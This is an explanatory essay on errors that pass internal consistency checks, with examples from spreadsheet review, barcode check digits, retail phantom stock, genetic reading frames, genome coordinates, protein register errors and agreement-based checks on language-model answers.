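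Individuals found 51% of the errors in one study by Galletta and colleagues in the 1990s and 66% in another, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls. In an experiment that Panko published in 1999, students worked alone and then met in teams of three to pool their findings. Individuals found 63% of the errors and teams found 83%, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). The teams improved most on the errors that individuals had found hardest to detect. For a later experiment without team meetings, *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of every possible group of three participants and got 81%.

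If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would miss about 5% of the errors (0.37³), but the real teams missed 17%. Some errors are evidently hard for everyone to find, so when one inspector misses an error, the others are more likely to miss it too. Panko also found that people caught far fewer errors in long formulas than in short ones. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that every study since the 1980s has found detailed inspection to be rare, so few organisations get even this much protection.

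Language models can do the same job faster, but their results have been uneven so far. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested 20 models on a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 12, the weakest found two, and the median was nine. Many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500.

Thorne's harder test used formulas that classify triangles, with four planted errors. Two of the errors made a formula return the wrong variable, for instance a different side instead of the shortest one. No model detected or fixed either. These errors resemble a misalignment because the formula still returns the length of a real side, but under the wrong name. Thorne gave the models the formulas in a single prompt, without follow-up questions, so an interactive review might have done better.

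*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could recognise error-free statements but struggled to locate and correct errors. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reached a similar result with stronger models and much larger files. Its 100 debugging tasks average 21 worksheets each, and the instructions don't give the location or type of the errors. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected about half of the cells that needed changing, but it got every cell right in only 12 of the 100 workbooks. It fixed 87% of the cells affected by wrong plus and minus signs, 58% of those affected by faulty lookups and 27% of those affected by wrong averages.

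These scores measure repair, which is harder than detection, so they aren't directly comparable with the 63% for people. More capable models have also come out since. But being better at reading spreadsheets doesn't help with a list like the shop's, where each wrong address is as plausible as the right one.

### Joining by identifier

The direct remedy is to pair names and addresses by a customer number instead of by position. The shop can give each customer a number and store it beside the name in one list and the address in the other. A program then fetches the address with the matching number, which database users call a join, so the order of the rows no longer matters. If someone deletes an address along with its number, one customer has no match, which is easy to see, and all the others keep the right address.

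Baggerly and Coombes adopted this principle after their work on the Duke papers. They had found that errors often arose when people separated data from its labels, for example by supplying measurements in one table and annotations in another "without an explicit joining feature". Sorting one column without the others does the same damage. Their group now writes most of its analyses in the programming language R, which can keep row and column labels attached to the numbers throughout a calculation. They also check for codes such as 0 and 1 used in place of words like "sensitive" and "resistant", since a reader can't tell which group a 0 means.

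A join matches the wrong records if the identifier column has slipped. Suppose the shop's clerk deletes a cell from the column of customer numbers beside the names, and the numbers below it move up. Brandt now has Costa's number. The number is genuine, no other customer has it, and the program finds Costa's address for it. Adding a second identifier, such as a date of birth, helps only if that column did not move with the first.

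This happened at Duke, where the probe set name was the identifier. If you look up the 45 entries in the published cisplatin list by name in the table of measurements, you find 43. The two missing entries are probe sets from the other chip, which got into the list through a different mistake. All 41 shifted entries match a name in the table, and only their activity across the cell lines shows that each should be one row further down.

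## Stock records and barcodes that agree with each other but not with the shelf

Shops identify products by the number printed under the barcode. The last digit, called the check digit, is calculated from all the others. A scanner or stock program can repeat the calculation and reject the number if the result doesn't match.

*How to calculate a check digit manually*, by GS1, the organisation behind barcode numbers, gives the rule for 13-digit codes. The first 12 digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, and the results are added. The check digit is the difference between that sum and the nearest equal or higher multiple of ten. GS1's example is 629104150021.

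| Digit | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Result | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The results add up to 57, and 60 − 57 = 3, so the full number is 6291041500213. Adding the check digit brings the sum to 60, and a valid code always gives a multiple of ten. Here is what happens when somebody types the number wrongly:

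| Typed number | Mistake | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6291047500213 | A 1 becomes a 7 | 66 | Rejected |
| 6921041500213 | The 2 and the 9 change places | 74 | Rejected |
| 2910415002136 | Every digit moves one place left, and the first goes to the end | 64 | Rejected |
| 6291041050213 | The 5 and the 0 beside it change places | 50 | Accepted |
| 9261041500213 | The 6 and the 9, two places apart, change places | 60 | Accepted |

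The rule catches every single wrong digit, because the sum changes by between 1 and 9, or by three times that, and none of these amounts is a multiple of ten. Swapping two neighbouring digits a and b changes the sum by 2(a − b), which is a multiple of ten only if they differ by 5. The rule therefore catches eight out of nine swaps of unequal neighbours. It never catches a swap of digits two places apart, since both have the same multiplier. (In 1969 the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published a more complicated check digit that catches every swap of neighbours.)

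The shift in the third row fails the check because moving the digits changes the multiplier applied to most of them. The shop's column of debts had no multipliers, so its total was the same in any order.

A check digit verifies that the barcode "is composed correctly", in the words of GS1 Belgium & Luxembourg, but it contains no information about what is in the box. Suppose a supplier puts the label for lemon yogurt on a carton of plain. Every scan from the warehouse to the till reads a genuine number with the right check digit. The delivery adds the carton to the lemon record and the sale removes it, so the record ends up correct and only someone who looks at the yogurt will notice the mistake. *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) lists wrong labels, from both suppliers and shops, among the common causes of inaccurate stock records.

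### Scans that cancel out

Stock records can also be wrong even when every label is right. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives an example in its summary of *Execution: The Missing Link in Retail Operations*, a study by DeHoratius, Raman and Ton. A customer brings one lemon yogurt and one plain yogurt to the till, and the cashier scans the lemon one twice. Kang and Gershwin explain that shops typically reward cashiers for speed, which encourages this shortcut when similar products have the same price.

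| | Lemon | Plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shelf before the sale | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Sold | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scanned | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left on the shelf | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Left in the record | 18 | 20 | 38 |

If each pot costs 80p, the customer correctly pays £1.60, and the till matches the receipt. The number of yogurts sold is right too. Like the bookkeeper who charges Mohan's sale to Ram, the cashier has moved an amount between two accounts without changing the total. Clothes shops make the same kind of error when an assistant exchanges a medium shirt for a large one without scanning either.

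One such scan does little harm, but after ten, the record for plain yogurt shows ten pots that don't exist. The shop will then reorder plain too late and lemon too early.

### Phantom stock

Phantom stock is stock that appears in the record but not in the shop. It can keep a shelf empty for months. Suppose a shop's software orders more toothpaste when the record falls to five tubes:

1. The record says eight, but shoplifters have taken six since the last count, so the shelf holds two.
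2. Customers buy those two. The record falls to six and the shelf is empty.
3. Six is more than five, so the software doesn't place an order.
4. Nothing can sell from an empty shelf, and no delivery is on its way, so the record stays at six.

The same thing happens the next day, because the software calculates each day's record from the previous one:

new record = old record + deliveries − scanned sales.

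Here that is 6 + 0 − 0 = 6. An auditor who recalculates the stock from the delivery notes and till receipts will also get 6, since neither records the theft.

Sales forecasts can make this worse. As Chicago Booth explains, forecasting software estimates demand from past sales. If it has no record that the shelf was empty, it treats the missing sales as a drop in demand and lowers the forecast. The retailer may then drop a product that customers still want. By then the stock record, the sales history and the forecast all agree with each other.

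Kang and Gershwin modeled how much unrecorded loss it takes to cause this. In their model, customers want an average of ten items a day, with a standard deviation of two. The software orders 50 more whenever the recorded stock plus anything already on order falls to 41 or below, and delivery takes three days. Customers want about 30 items in that time, which leaves 11 in reserve. With no losses, the shop fails to meet only 0.5% of demand over a year.

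| Unrecorded losses, as a share of demand | Demand the shop fails to meet |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 2.4% | More than half |

At a loss rate of 1%, one item disappears every ten days, which uses up the reserve of 11 within about 110 days. After that, the shelf tends to run out before each delivery arrives, and it stays empty for longer each time. Once the losses exceed 41, the record stays above 41 even when the shelf is empty, so the software stops ordering. Kang and Gershwin call this a replenishment freeze. They calculate that the lost sales can be ten to twenty times the number of items stolen.

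Faster deliveries make the problem worse. A shop that receives its orders quickly needs a smaller reserve, so fewer losses are enough to stop it from ordering. With losses of 1%, ordering stops after 349 days on average if deliveries take two days, after 225 if they take one, and after 95 if they are instant. With instant deliveries, the shop leaves three quarters of the year's demand unmet.

A loss of 1% is realistic. Kang and Gershwin cite a survey of 200 companies by the industry group ECR Europe, which put retailers' unexplained losses at about 1% of sales. They also describe a test in which observers counted a manufacturer's best-selling product every week in dozens of shops. The records were correct at the start, but after eight weeks they overstated the stock by an average of 5% of sales. But the model's results are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because in the model nobody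 counts the stock or questions an empty shelf for a year.

### How many records are wrong

In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, the benchmark for later studies, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% did not match the physical count. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the errors, while differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%, so the bad records were not mainly caused by a few badly run stores.

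Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise at a large British grocer with fresh food and frequent promotions. Their paper, *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, appeared in the *Journal of Business Logistics* in July 2026. It covers about 24,000 products in 11 stores, where an outside company counts the stock up to four times a year. Again, 65% of the records were wrong.

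They define the error as the count minus the record. If the record says 12 and the shelf holds 9, the error is −3, so a negative error means phantom stock. They found:

| Record | Share of records | Average error in units |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 39.4% | −5.9 |
| Correct | 35.3% | 0 |
| Too low | 25.3% | +6.6 |

The average error was only −0.66 units because positive and negative errors mostly cancelled. If you ignore the signs, the average was 4.05 units. A manager who compared the total stock with the system's total would think the records were much more accurate than they were.

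Records were less accurate for products with more stock, more frequent deliveries or a short shelf life. They were slightly more accurate for products on promotion, perhaps because staff have to verify promotional stock and prices. These are correlations, and Rekik and colleagues say finding the root causes will take further research.

Other researchers subtract the other way. *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* (DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the count from the record, so the same three missing items give +3. Anyone who merges the two data sets without reversing the signs in one of them will treat missing stock as surplus, and the average size of the errors won't reveal the mistake. Retailers have little consensus on how to measure these errors, according to *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*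 (Glock, Syntetos and Rekik, 2025). Most often they record only whether each figure is right or wrong, which leaves out the direction of the error.

### What a full count did for sales

Rekik and colleagues also tested whether correcting the records increases sales. They matched two of the grocer's city-centre convenience stores and tossed a coin to choose which one would get a full count. They then compared sales of 5,657 products, all sold in both stores, for two months before and two months after. Their estimates imply these average sales per product:

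| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted store | £3.96 | £3.67 | −£0.29 |
| Other store | £4.21 | £3.53 | −£0.69 |

Sales per product fell in both stores, but by £0.40 less in the counted one. The paper's 11% rise is that difference divided by the other store's £3.53. Without the count, the counted store would probably have sold about £3.27 per product, which would make the rise about 12%.

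All of the gain came from products whose records had been too high. These sold £1.05 more than expected, while products with correct records, or records that were too low, showed no significant change. This fits the toothpaste example, since correcting phantom stock restarts the orders. It also suggests that tidying the store for the count didn't raise sales by itself.

The £1.05 may be too high, though, because the calculation doesn't account for how much these products sold before the count. In the 11-store data, products with overstated records tended to sell slightly more anyway. Perishable goods gained about £0.81 each and other goods £0.20, but perishables sell three to four times as much, so the percentage gains were similar.

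With only one store in each group, anything else that changed in either store during those months could look like an effect of the count. Rekik and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they didn't observe the shelves filling up again. A larger trial, reported by Rekik, Syntetos and Glock (2019) in *Measuring the sales impact of improving inventory records*, found a smaller gain of 4–8%. It compared counted and uncounted stores among about 100 stores from seven European retailers, according to Retail Today's *New Report Demonstrates the Importance of Inventory Record Accuracy*. I would be wary of expecting either figure in a particular shop, but a gain is plausible.

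### Choosing what to count

Counting a whole store is expensive, so retailers also count a few products at a time. DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues compared rules for choosing which products to count at dm, a German drugstore chain. Teams of students counted about 500 products in each of ten stores, and the researchers checked which rules would have put the products with wrong records first. About 31% of the records were wrong, and between 0.4% and 2.0% of products in each store had run out without the system showing it.

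The best rule for choosing which products to count depended on the aim. Starting with the products that had sold most since their last count worked well for finding wrong records of any kind, because every sale is another chance for a mistake. Counting 4% of the products in this order found 8.7% of the wrong records, about twice as many as a random choice. About two in three of the products counted had a wrong record.

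Counting the products with the lowest positive stock on record first was a better way to find empty shelves, because when the recorded stock is low, even a small error can mean that none is left. Counting 4% of the products this way found 42% of the hidden stockouts, over eight times as many as a random choice. But this method was worse than chance at finding wrong records in general.

A more elaborate method did well at both. It keeps a probability for every possible stock level of each product and updates these after each day's sales. In a simplified example, suppose that 1% of products have run out unnoticed, and that one product normally sells on nine days out of ten. If it were on the shelf, three days in a row without a sale would have a probability of only 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so after three such days the probability that it has run out rises from 1% to 91%. If the product normally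 sells on one day in ten, three days without a sale raise the probability only to 1.4%, and it takes 66 days in a row without a sale to reach 91%.

The system's data can therefore point to phantom stock when the product sells quickly and the shelf is completely empty. To detect this, the system needs a reliable estimate of normal sales, which an earlier unnoticed stockout may have distorted. A negative stock record is an even clearer sign of an error, because a shop can't hold less than zero of a product, and dm automatically adds such products to its daily counting list.

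If the record shows 12 and the shelf holds 10, customers can still buy the product and sales look normal. DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues think this is why even their best method found fewer than 9% of the wrong records but around 40% of the hidden stockouts. The errors for the two yogurts don't show up either until one grows large enough to affect sales or orders.

Newer software may do better by learning from past counts. In September, Cardiff University (2026) announced a model based on more than 1.3 million such observations from six grocers. It uses data that retailers already collect, finds about 19% more errors than leading conventional methods, and flags over 80% of phantom stock before it causes significant losses. Staff still have to count the flagged items to get the right number.

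Counts can also be wrong. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study by Rinehart in which about 80% of the discrepancies came from the procedures for correcting them. A clerk who copies the expected figure from a screen has only compared the system with itself. At dm, two students counted every product separately, scanned it to avoid confusing similar packages, and checked the back room and nearby shelves for misplaced items.

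## Reading frames in genes and register errors in protein models

A gene is a sequence written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, which a cell reads in groups of three called codons. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 stand for one of the 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the other three (TAA, TAG and TGA) mean "stop". Nothing marks where one codon ends and the next begins. The cell finds a start signal, usually ATG, and counts in threes from there. The starting position sets the reading frame, and there are three possible frames in each direction.

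Here is an invented fragment of a gene, before and after it loses its fourth letter:

| Original codon | Amino acid | Codon after the loss | Amino acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATG | Methionine | ATG | Methionine |
| GCA | Alanine | CAT | Histidine |
| TTC | Phenylalanine | TCG | Serine |
| GAC | Aspartate | ACC | Threonine |
| CTC | Leucine | TCA | Serine |
| AAG | Lysine | AGG | Arginine |
| GGT | Glycine | GTC | Valine |
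| CAC | Histidine | AC… | |

Every complete codon in the third column is valid, but every amino acid after the first is wrong. Deleting three neighbouring letters can do less damage than deleting one. Deleting GCA, for example, removes the alanine and leaves the rest of the protein correct.

A frame shift is only partly hidden, though, because the wrong frame eventually reaches a stop codon. If the fifth codon were CTG instead of CTC, the original protein would be the same, since both codons stand for leucine. But the shifted version would read ATG CAT TCG ACC TGA and end after four amino acids. Because a stop codon is also valid, the early ending reveals the error only to someone who knows roughly how long the protein should be.

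In a random sequence with equal amounts of the four letters, each codon has a 3 in 64 chance of being a stop. The probability that a wrong frame runs for n codons without a stop is therefore (61/64)ⁿ, which is about 0.62 for 10 codons and 0.008 for 100. A shift near the start of a long gene almost always cuts the protein short, but one near the end often goes unnoticed.

### How real genes differ from random ones

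Real genomes seldom contain equal amounts of the four letters. Stop codons are rich in A and T, so they are rarer in genomes with a lot of G and C. Wesp, Theißen and Schuster (2023), in *Statistical analysis of synonymous and stop codons in pseudo-random and real sequences*, give the share of stops among random codons as (1 − g)²(1 + g)/8, where g is the fraction of letters that are G or C. Their formula leads to these figures:

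| G and C | Stops among codons | Chance of no stop in 10 codons | Chance of no stop in 100 codons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.0% | 0.44 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 4.7% | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 70% | 1.9% | 0.82 | 0.145 |

Bacteria show the same trend. An open reading frame is a stretch from a start codon to a stop. According to *Predicting Statistical Properties of Open Reading Frames in Bacterial Genomes*, three quarters of these stretches are shorter than 15 codons in a genome with 21.4% G and C, and shorter than 195 codons in one with 75.9%. For random sequences of the same composition, the formula gives about 14 and 108 codons. The second genome's figure is well above the random one, partly because the count includes genuine genes, which have no stops inside them.

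Evolution may also have favored extra stops in the wrong frames, because a cell wastes less material if it abandons a shifted protein early. Biologists call this the ambush hypothesis. The choice between CTC and CTG shows how it could work without changing any protein. Abrahams and Hurst (2018), in *Refining the Ambush Hypothesis*, tested it on 694 bacterial genomes by shuffling the order of the codons within each gene, which keeps the codons but breaks up the pairs that create hidden stops. Only 124 genomes had significantly more hidden stops than their shuffled versions. When the two wrong frames were tested separately, 367 genomes had a significant excess in the frame a cell enters by skipping one letter, but only 101 did in the other, and many genomes had fewer hidden stops than expected.

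Abrahams and Hurst neither accept nor reject the hypothesis. *Emergence Biases in Molecular Evolution* is more favourable, noting that yeast tends to prefer the codons that could create the most stops after a frameshift. But Abrahams and Hurst cite earlier work suggesting that the proportions of the four letters might explain almost all of such a preference.

### A code without commas

Before anyone knew which codons stood for which amino acids, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered whether the genetic code might expose every shift at once. *Comma-less Codes*, a note they circulated among colleagues and developed into a paper the following year, divides codons into "sense" and "nonsense". Only sense codons stand for amino acids, and they must be chosen so that when any two are side by side, every triplet spanning the join is nonsense. Reading from the wrong letter then produces a nonsense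 codon immediately.

Such a code can have at most 20 sense codons:

1. AAA can't be one of them, because AAAAAA reads as AAA from the first letter, the second or the third. The same goes for CCC, GGG and TTT, which leaves 60 codons.
2. If ACG is sense, a gene may contain ACGACG. This includes CGA and GAC across the join, so both of those must be nonsense.
3. The 60 codons form 20 such groups of three, and each group can supply only one sense codon.

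Crick and colleagues also showed how to reach 20. In one of their solutions, with the letters in alphabetical order, a codon is sense if its middle letter comes after the first and not before the third, as in ATG and CTC. When two sense codons, xyz and uvw, are next to each other, starting one letter late gives yzu, which is not sense because z does not come after y. Starting two letters late gives zuv, which is not sense because u comes before v.

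Twenty is also the number of amino acids, which made the idea very attractive, though the 1956 note was careful about its chances and remarked that "in any case it makes a nice problem". The idea was wrong. Experimenters found that TTT stands for phenylalanine, and *A role for circular code properties in translation* gives this as a main reason why biologists dropped comma-free codes. Real cells use all 64 codons, whereas a comma-free code has to leave 44 without a meaning to make every shift visible, much as a barcode reserves a digit for catching typing mistakes.

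### Positions in genome files

Genome researchers often store a stretch of DNA as a chromosome, a start and an end instead of as letters. Some file formats number the first letter of a chromosome 1 and include both ends of a range. The popular BED format numbers the first letter 0 and leaves the end position out of the range. In the invented fragment, the codon GCA runs from 4 to 6 in the first system and from 3 to 6 in BED. If a program reads BED starts as positions in the first system, every start lands one letter too early, but the order of the starts and the distances between them stay the same.

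Format checks can't find this offset. In *Assessing and assuring interoperability of a genomics file format*, Niu, Roberts and colleagues (2022) used 92 test files to see whether programs accept valid BED files and reject invalid ones. Of 80 software packages, 75 handled fewer than 70% of the tests correctly. But even a program that passed every test could accept a file with every position off by one, because the tests cover things like number ranges and permitted characters.

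Some formats also record the letter expected at each position, which a program can compare with the reference genome. A wrong position will match by chance about one time in four, but ten wrong positions will all match only about once in a million. BED files needn't contain any letters, so this check isn't always possible. *SNPTracker* instead looks positions up in a catalogue of known genetic variants. It assumes that positions count from 1 and automatically corrects those that count from 0.

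Positions also depend on the version of the reference genome. A newer version fills gaps and corrects mistakes, and *hg19KIndel* notes that even one insertion or deletion can move everything after it. In *Genome build information is an essential part of genomic track files*, Kanduri, Domanska and colleagues (2017) divided the human reference genome hg19 into about 3.1 million blocks of 1,000 letters and tried to convert each block's position to the next version, hg38. About 7.7% could not be converted. Only 0.65% of the others had the same position in both versions, and most blocks had moved by more than 30,000 letters.

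The hg19 and hg38 versions of the human genome use the same chromosome names and similar position numbers, so a program that looks for overlaps between a file from each will run normally and give a wrong answer. Kanduri and colleagues compare positions without a version to "house numbers without a street name". They found that none of 26,503 BED files from ENCODE, a large public database, gave the version in the file name or the header, although ENCODE recorded it separately.

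They also built a tool that guesses the version, and it was right for 98.2% of 223 test files. It relies on positions that exist in only one version, so it can't help when every position in a file exists in both. Once the version is known, other software can convert the positions. But *Converting single nucleotide variants between genome builds* notes that such converters rely mainly on the position, so if that is off by one to begin with, they have nothing to check it against.

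A different kind of conversion mistake affected a 2012 study of fragile sites, where chromosomes tend to break. A *Corrigendum* (2016) in *Genome Research* reported that some positions were accidentally "truncated", losing digits or precision, during conversion from an older system based on the visible bands of chromosomes. This moved five of the 76 fragile sites and 11 of the control regions. After the correction, seven control regions overlapped with fragile sites and had to be removed. A check for overlap between the two groups would have passed those seven regions only because their positions, or those of the fragile sites, were wrong.

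### Proteins with their labels out of place

To find a protein's shape, researchers usually scatter X-rays off a crystal of it or image frozen copies with an electron microscope (cryo-EM). Both methods produce a three-dimensional map that is densest where the atoms are. Researchers trace the protein's chain through the map, then label each position with an amino acid from the known sequence. Each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, has its own side chain attached to a backbone that is much the same throughout.

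In a register error, the backbone is in the right place but a stretch of labels is shifted along it, as the names were in the Duke gene lists. This happens most easily where the map is blurred and no bulky side chains serve as landmarks. Crystallographers measure a map's sharpness in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), and a higher number means a blurrier map.

Geometry checks examine bond lengths, bond angles and backbone torsion angles. Shifting the residue labels along a correct backbone need not change any of these. It does change which side chain sits at each position. A large side chain in a small space may clash with its neighbours, but a small one in a large space does not.

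One example is a structure, published in 2020 at a high resolution of 2.5 ångströms, of the enzyme that copies the genome of the virus behind COVID-19, with the drug remdesivir attached. *Sequence-assignment validation in cryo-EM models with checkMySequence* (Chojnowski, 2022) describes how 15 residues at one end were shifted by nine positions in the sequence. The model had threonine, which is small, where the map had room for the larger tyrosine. The whole fragment had shifted together, so the backbone showed no strain at either end. Measures of fit to the map did not reveal the error because they are better at detecting atoms outside the density than density without atoms. Other scientists found the error by close inspection, and the original team corrected it.

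Chojnowski's program, checkMySequence, automates that inspection. A neural network uses the backbone and the map to estimate how likely each type of amino acid is at each position. The program then slides a fragment of the chain along the protein's sequence to find the best match. If that match differs from the position in the model and is unlikely to be due to chance, the program reports a possible register error and suggests the new position. It starts with fragments of 20 residues and goes up to 60 where the map is blurred, so it usually misses errors of ten residues or fewer.

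In *Sequence-assignment validation in protein crystal structure models with checkMySequence*, Chojnowski (2023) ran the program on 10,000 crystal structures and found plausible register errors in 70. One was a protein shaped like a propeller with seven similar blades, which looks almost the same when turned by one blade. In three of the crystal's five copies of the protein, some blades were mislabelled as others up to 200 residues away. In this case the model showed signs of trouble, including many atoms too close together. Correcting the labels and rebuilding the chains cut the clash score from 27 to 4.

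### Comparing contacts with AlphaFold2

Where the map is too blurred to identify side chains, a check needs another source of information. AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It draws partly on related proteins in other species, because when two residues touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. It therefore also predicts which numbered residues should be close together.

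Sánchez Rodríguez, Chojnowski and colleagues (2022), in *Using deep-learning predictions of inter-residue distances for model validation*, turned this into a test called conkit-validate. It lists the pairs of residues within 8 ångströms of each other in the model, lists the pairs that AlphaFold2 predicts, and finds the alignment that makes the most pairs match. In this simplified example, somebody has labelled one strand of a protein one place too high:

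| Predicted contact | Contact in the model | After moving the first strand's labels back by one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 50 | 21 and 50 | 20 and 50 |
| 22 and 48 | 23 and 48 | 22 and 48 |
| 24 and 46 | 25 and 46 | 24 and 46 |

None of the contacts match before the shift and all of them match after it, so the test both exposes the error and suggests the correction. It can also find an offset that runs through a complete protein. In one structure from 2017, all the labels on a chain of 326 residues seemed to be ten places out. Three years later, another team deposited a sharper structure with the labels in the corrected positions.

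Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues tested the alignment on models from past modelling competitions, which contained 76 known register errors. It found 71 and gave the right correction for each. The five it missed were all shorter than ten residues. It also raised six false alarms. To reduce false alarms in later work, they discard a warning if the flagged stretch has too few predicted contacts, if AlphaFold2 has low confidence in it, or if the model and the prediction differ too much in shape.

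### One structure in six

The team then applied the test to 16,662 structures with resolutions between 3 and 5 ångströms from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors in PDB depositions* (Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues, 2024) reports possible register errors in 2,954 of them, about 18%. Two thirds of the shifts were by a single residue, and two thirds affected 15 residues or fewer. Only 2.3% of residues were involved, so most of these models are largely right. The share of structures with a possible error rose from about 10% at 3 ångströms to about 20% beyond 3.7.

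Geometry checks would have missed many of these errors. Stretches with a suspected shift had only slightly more geometric faults than random stretches from the same models, and many had no fault that would have revealed the shift.

To check the warnings, the researchers looked for sharper crystal structures of the same proteins, at 2.5 ångströms or better. They found 147, covering 403 of the 4,606 distinct errors. For 350 of the 403, or 87%, the test found no error in the sharper structure, which suggests that better data had led people to the register supported by AlphaFold2's predictions. This is good evidence, but it covers less than a tenth of the errors, and many of these structures were probably in AlphaFold2's training data.

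As a separate test, the researchers replaced each suspect stretch with AlphaFold2's version, and the fit to the experimental map improved in about 80% of cases. Some of that gain may come from a better backbone rather than better labels, since the replacement changed both.

Agreement with checkMySequence was much weaker. Of the 1,556 errors long enough for that program to find, it flagged only 90. Blurred maps probably explain much of the gap, but I would not treat all 4,606 warnings as confirmed. The filters also remove real errors. In 70% of the structures where only checkMySequence reported a problem, conkit-validate had found the same problem but filtered it out.

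AlphaFold2 can be wrong as well. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues examined three cases where the warning persisted in a very high-resolution structure and found a different explanation for each. For a bacterial flavoprotein, the deposited model was probably wrong, since the same laboratory used AlphaFold2's register in structures it deposited six years later. For a protein from ticks, two crystal structures and two structures from another experimental method disagreed with AlphaFold2. For the third, FimH, the maps supported both registers, each in different crystals. A few proteins switch between two quite different shapes, and the test will tend to flag one of them as a mistake. The test is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives.

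### Building and validating

According to Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues, a key principle of their field is that validation should use properties the software did not optimise while building the model. Modelling programs pull bond lengths and angles towards ideal values, so ideal values in the finished model are weak evidence that it is right.

Backbone angles used to be a better test. A Ramachandran plot shows each residue's two main backbone angles against each other, and only some combinations are physically favorable. Then programs began to push the angles towards those combinations. Some models now have no outliers on the plot, yet their angles form patterns that don't occur in real proteins.

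Crystallographers follow the same principle with their measurements. Since the early 1990s they have set some aside, fitted the model to the rest and scored it on the data they held back. This score, called R-free, is lower for better models. It guards against gross errors but is poor at detecting small register shifts, even though the held-back data are not used to fit the model. When Chojnowski corrected a slipped helix in a bacterial enzyme, the local fit to the map rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but R-free fell only from 0.291 to 0.289 because the correction changed just 18 of more than 2,000 atoms.

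The principle now applies to AlphaFold2 too. The structures in the 2024 survey were all in the archive by April 2022, less than a year after AlphaFold2's release, so most of their builders can't have used it. Many researchers now start from a predicted structure and adjust it to fit the map. That should prevent many register errors, because the predictions are usually right. But where a prediction is wrong and the mistake remains in the finished model, the model will agree with AlphaFold2's contacts. For those models checkMySequence is the more independent test, particularly in cryo-EM, where the map doesn't depend on the model. In crystallography, software calculates the map partly from the model, so an error in the labels can leave traces in the map that seem to support it.

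## Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

Answers sampled from one language model aren't independent, just as a protein model built from an AlphaFold2 prediction isn't independent of AlphaFold2. But when two sampled answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answer.

Computer programs are a good test case because anyone can run them and compare the results. Suppose a programmer asks a model twice for a function that finds the median of a list. Given 1, 3, 5 and 9, one program returns 4, the average of the two middle values, and the other returns 3. If the task has only one correct output for each input, at least one of the programs has a bug.

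Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measurement. Let E be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a typical input. Let I, the incoherence, be the probability that two generated programs give different outputs. They can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of these has probability E, so

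I ≤ 2E.

If pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task and about 1,000 inputs. A model's programs disagreed on 69% of the tasks where it made errors in one set and 66% in the other. Ranking the models by how often their programs agreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness. More varied samples exposed more errors. For GPT-4o on the larger set, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of faulty tasks detected from 54% to 81%.

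The same reasoning applies to systems whose answers people can't grade. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* describes a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent boards, and a model acting as a judge that granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

But the inequality I ≤ 2E sets only a minimum for the error rate. If every program returns the lower of the two middle values, I is zero and the programs are wrong on almost every list of even length. In the larger set of tasks, agreement was fairly weak evidence of correctness. The average error rate was 30% overall and 19% on tasks where the ten programs never disagreed.

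### Majority voting and semantic entropy

Majority voting uses agreement to choose an answer:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Return the most common one.

Semantic entropy uses agreement to estimate whether an answer is reliable. It is the detector, mentioned earlier, that groups answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of the samples in the i-th group, the entropy is

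H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread out. A high value is a warning. Here are four possible results from asking a model ten times for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| Ten answers | Majority answer | Entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Sydney, 1 Canberra | Sydney | 0.33 | No |
| 9 Canberra, 1 Sydney | Canberra | 0.33 | Yes |
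| 4 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 3 Melbourne | Canberra | 1.09 | Yes |
| 10 Sydney | Sydney | 0 | No |

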